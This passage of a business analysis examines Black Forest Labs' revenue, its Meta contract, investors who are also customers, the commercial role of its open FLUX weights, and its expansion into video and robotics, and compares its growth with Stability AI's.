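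Meta accounts for $140 million of the $300 million in contracts, and Adobe, Canva, Snap and the other partners share the rest. Meta's payments also rise quickly. If the contract's second year began in September 2026, Meta now pays about $8.75 million a month, more than Black Forest Labs' entire monthly income in August 2025.

The company's revenue for 2026 is not public. If Meta kept to the reported terms, it would have paid about $58 million in 2026. To reach the forecast of $300 million in recurring revenue, the company would need $195 million a year from customers other than Meta, about twice the annual rate it was earning from all its customers in August 2025. It could have reached the forecast, since it began selling video in 2026, but nothing published confirms it.

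There is no public evidence that Black Forest Labs makes a profit, but its staff is small enough to make one plausible. If 100 employees cost $300,000 each, the payroll would be $30 million, less than a third of the 2025 revenue rate. Training costs are the large unknown, because a model that learns from video needs far more computing than an image model. Rombach told Lazarus that the aim was a sustainable company that would not be "too dependent on capital markets".

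### Investors who are also customers

Black Forest Labs raised $300 million in December 2025 at a valuation of $3.25 billion. Sifted's *German AI startup Black Forest Labs raises $300m Series B* (2025) puts the total raised at more than $450 million in just over a year, which implies an unannounced earlier round of roughly $120 million. Rombach told Handelsblatt that the company wanted to concentrate on building the models.

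Investors valued Black Forest Labs at $3.25 billion, about 34 times its recurring revenue as of August 2025. They were betting on growth, as Stability AI's backers did in 2022, but Black Forest Labs already had contracts with large companies, while Stability AI had hardly any revenue when investors valued it at $1 billion.

Some of those companies also bought shares. TechNode Global lists Canva, the venture arms of Figma and Adobe, Deutsche Telekom's investment fund and the stock-picture company Shutterstock among the investors. GTAI's *German Start-Up Joins AI Elite* confirms that customers took part and quotes Rombach as saying that more investors wanted to join than the company could accept. A customer that owns shares has some reason to keep buying, so its orders are slightly weaker evidence of the product's value. The effect is probably small for a company the size of Adobe, which is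 unlikely to put a poor model into Photoshop to protect a minor investment.

### Do the free models bring in the paying customers?

Blattmann described the free models to Lazarus as a sales method: "Open source is just a very good way of extending a funnel". People download a model, companies notice what the community does with it, and some of those companies become customers. He recalled that in the early days hobbyists' fine-tuned models could put products into new scenes, which is what marketing departments wanted.

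Rombach said roughly half of the company's income came from usage, such as API calls, and half from enterprise licensing. Open weights could directly account for no more than the licensing half. That half probably also includes private licences for closed models, but he did not say how much they contribute.

Judging by the 2025 price list, standard licences for the open models probably bring in only a small part of the company's licence income. At $11,988 a year, about 4,000 companies would have to buy one to reach $48 million, half of $96 million. The Meta contract is worth as much in its first year as 2,900 standard licences. The company had about 50 employees in late 2025, so it more likely earned most of its licence income from a few negotiated contracts.

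The free models may still have led those large customers to the company. The best-documented case is Envato, which sells subscriptions to stock photos, video templates and fonts. According to Black Forest Labs' *How Envato Built Its Creative AI Engine on FLUX* (2026), Envato first tried FLUX through another company's platform and then signed a contract with the developer. The contract gave it early access to new models, private servers for testing speed and direct contact with the team. Envato offered FLUX.2 to its users on launch day. The page dates the first tests to early 2023, more than a year before FLUX existed, so the year must be wrong.

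Envato's users had made more than 51 million pictures with FLUX by June 2026. Envato was introduced to FLUX by a hosting provider that Black Forest Labs had allowed to sell it, and later paid Black Forest Labs directly, which supports part of Blattmann's argument.

But the case study does not name the model that Envato tested, and hosts also sell the closed [pro] models under contract. Because Envato used an online platform, it could have followed the same path if Black Forest Labs had never published any weights. Afterwards it valued early access and support, which don't come with downloaded weights.

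The sums are also modest. At 4 cents each, 51 million pictures would have cost about $2 million, and a large customer probably pays less. The first year of Meta's deal is worth more than 17 times as much. FLUX makes only about a quarter of the pictures on Envato. Envato's software chooses a model for each request, so the company could move work to a cheaper rival without its users noticing.

Other customers have more need for the weights. Mercedes-Benz is developing models for its marketing with Black Forest Labs, and *Fashion production enters its next generation* (2026) announced TEXTUR 1, a FLUX-based model for pictures of clothing made with the German company Graswald AI. According to Black Forest Labs, ASUS sells laptops on which FLUX.2 [klein] runs without an internet connection. A closed API could not work offline, but these companies deal directly with Black Forest Labs, so it could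 give them the weights privately, as it already does for customers who license its closed models.

The free weights probably help most with reputation, which is hard to buy. In Black Forest Labs' *Our co-founder and CEO urges G7 leaders to back open innovation* (2026), Rombach told heads of government that his team had co-developed three of the five most popular open generative models. Few companies with 90 employees get to speak at the G7. But the company already had much of this reputation before it released FLUX in August 2024. An Adobe executive has said that the founders' work on latent diffusion and Stable Diffusion set them apart from the first meeting.

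### Customers that can build their own

Large technology companies can afford contracts worth tens of millions, but they can also replace the supplier. According to Startbase, xAI has replaced Black Forest Labs, and Grok now relies on xAI's own image model. Krea, a design app, worked with Black Forest Labs in 2025 on a special version of FLUX.1 [dev], then released its own Krea 2 models a year later.

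Meta may go the same way, now that it has its own closed model, Muse Image. Parameter also reports that Meta made a separate deal with Midjourney in 2025. There is no public evidence that Meta has reduced its use of FLUX, and the reported commitment runs until about September 2027. But with a strong image model of its own, Meta has little reason to renew a contract worth $105 million a year unless FLUX can do something that model can't.

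Losing Meta would hurt Black Forest Labs more than losing thousands of small licence holders, who are unlikely to leave all at once. Free weights bring in little money today, but if they mostly attract small businesses, they could eventually make the company's income steadier. The new licence plans for small teams and agencies are a sensible step in that direction.

### Video and robots

Black Forest Labs is also moving beyond pictures with FLUX 3, which it trained on images, video and sound together. The model can produce clips of up to 20 seconds with matching audio, continue an existing clip or carry a character into a new scene. In the company's early tests, people preferred FLUX 3's videos 77% of the time over those from Runway's Gen-4.5, but only 52% of the time over those from Google's Gemini Omni Flash or ByteDance's Seedance 2.0.

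Black Forest Labs has not released the weights of FLUX 3 Video. It sells another version, FLUX 3 Max, only through the hosting provider fal. It therefore depends on fal to sell this model, even though the two companies compete to sell access to its open models.

Robotics is at an earlier stage. Black Forest Labs and the Swiss company mimic robotics adapted FLUX 3 to control robot hands and are testing the system on production tasks at the carmaker Audi. In this field Black Forest Labs does publish weights for FLUX 3 Action, a 7-billion-parameter model that predicts the movements of a robot or a game character. The company seems to release weights where few customers are ready to pay and it wants others to experiment, and to keep models closed where a market already exists.

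Video could strengthen the image business, because one training programme now serves several products. FLUX 3 Image Klein benefits from the larger family's training, so image sales no longer have to cover the whole cost of training. Video customers would then help pay for the free image model, much as Alibaba's cloud customers do for Qwen-Image.

It also makes Black Forest Labs a weaker example of a company supporting itself with open-weight image models. Sacra warns that video needs much more computing and could reduce the company's margins. Stability AI has meanwhile turned towards music, so both of the best-known specialists in open image models have concluded that they need to sell something else as well.

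### Why the same researchers earned more the second time

Many of the same people worked on Stable Diffusion and FLUX, so a difference in research talent can't explain much of the difference in income. The table compares the two companies at similar ages.

| | Stability AI | Black Forest Labs |
|---|---|---|
| First well-known model | August 2022 | August 2024 |
| Income in the month a year later | $1.2 million | About $8 million |
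| First large investment | $101 million | $31 million |
| Best model at the start | Free, including for businesses | Closed |
| Work in the first year | Images, language, audio and video | Images, with video planned |

Black Forest Labs stayed small. Air Street Press reports that it grew from 15 to more than 40 people in under a year, and movetheneedle.news reports a team of 100 in October 2026. Stability AI expected to spend $54 million in 2023 on costs other than computing, mostly staff. Divided among the 50 or so people at Black Forest Labs in late 2025, that budget would come to more than $1 million each.

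It is less certain that Black Forest Labs spent little overall. Before the December 2025 round it had raised about $150 million, and on the straight-line estimate it had earned about $75 million. Without borrowing, it could have spent up to $225 million in its first 16 months, or $14 million a month. Stability AI forecast costs of nearly $13 million a month for 2023. Black Forest Labs could therefore have spent just as fast and survived because it had more money coming in. Low spending may have helped, but it would not explain the company's higher income.

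Timing may well have helped Black Forest Labs. Snap and Canva both discussed deals with Stability AI that fell through, and both later signed with Black Forest Labs. By then, large apps had seen that their users wanted AI pictures. The market had clearly grown for both companies. Stability AI's revenue also rose sharply, to about $56 million in 2024. This was slightly more than Black Forest Labs probably earned in its first twelve months, although Stability AI's total may include other products.

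Snap and Canva may also have changed their minds because the product was better. Stability AI's free models were far behind Midjourney in 2023, while FLUX.1 [pro] was the best model available at its release and was offered only to paying customers. Sacra's *Black Forest Labs Challenges Stability AI* adds that Stability AI's managers were busy with financing and a change of leadership while Black Forest Labs was releasing a clear range of products. That fits the record, but Sacra offers no way to measure how much it mattered.

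Hobbyists seem to have cared more about the quality of the middle model, FLUX.1 [dev], than about its licence. They accepted stricter terms for it than those they had rejected for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium less than two months earlier, so timing can't explain the different reception.
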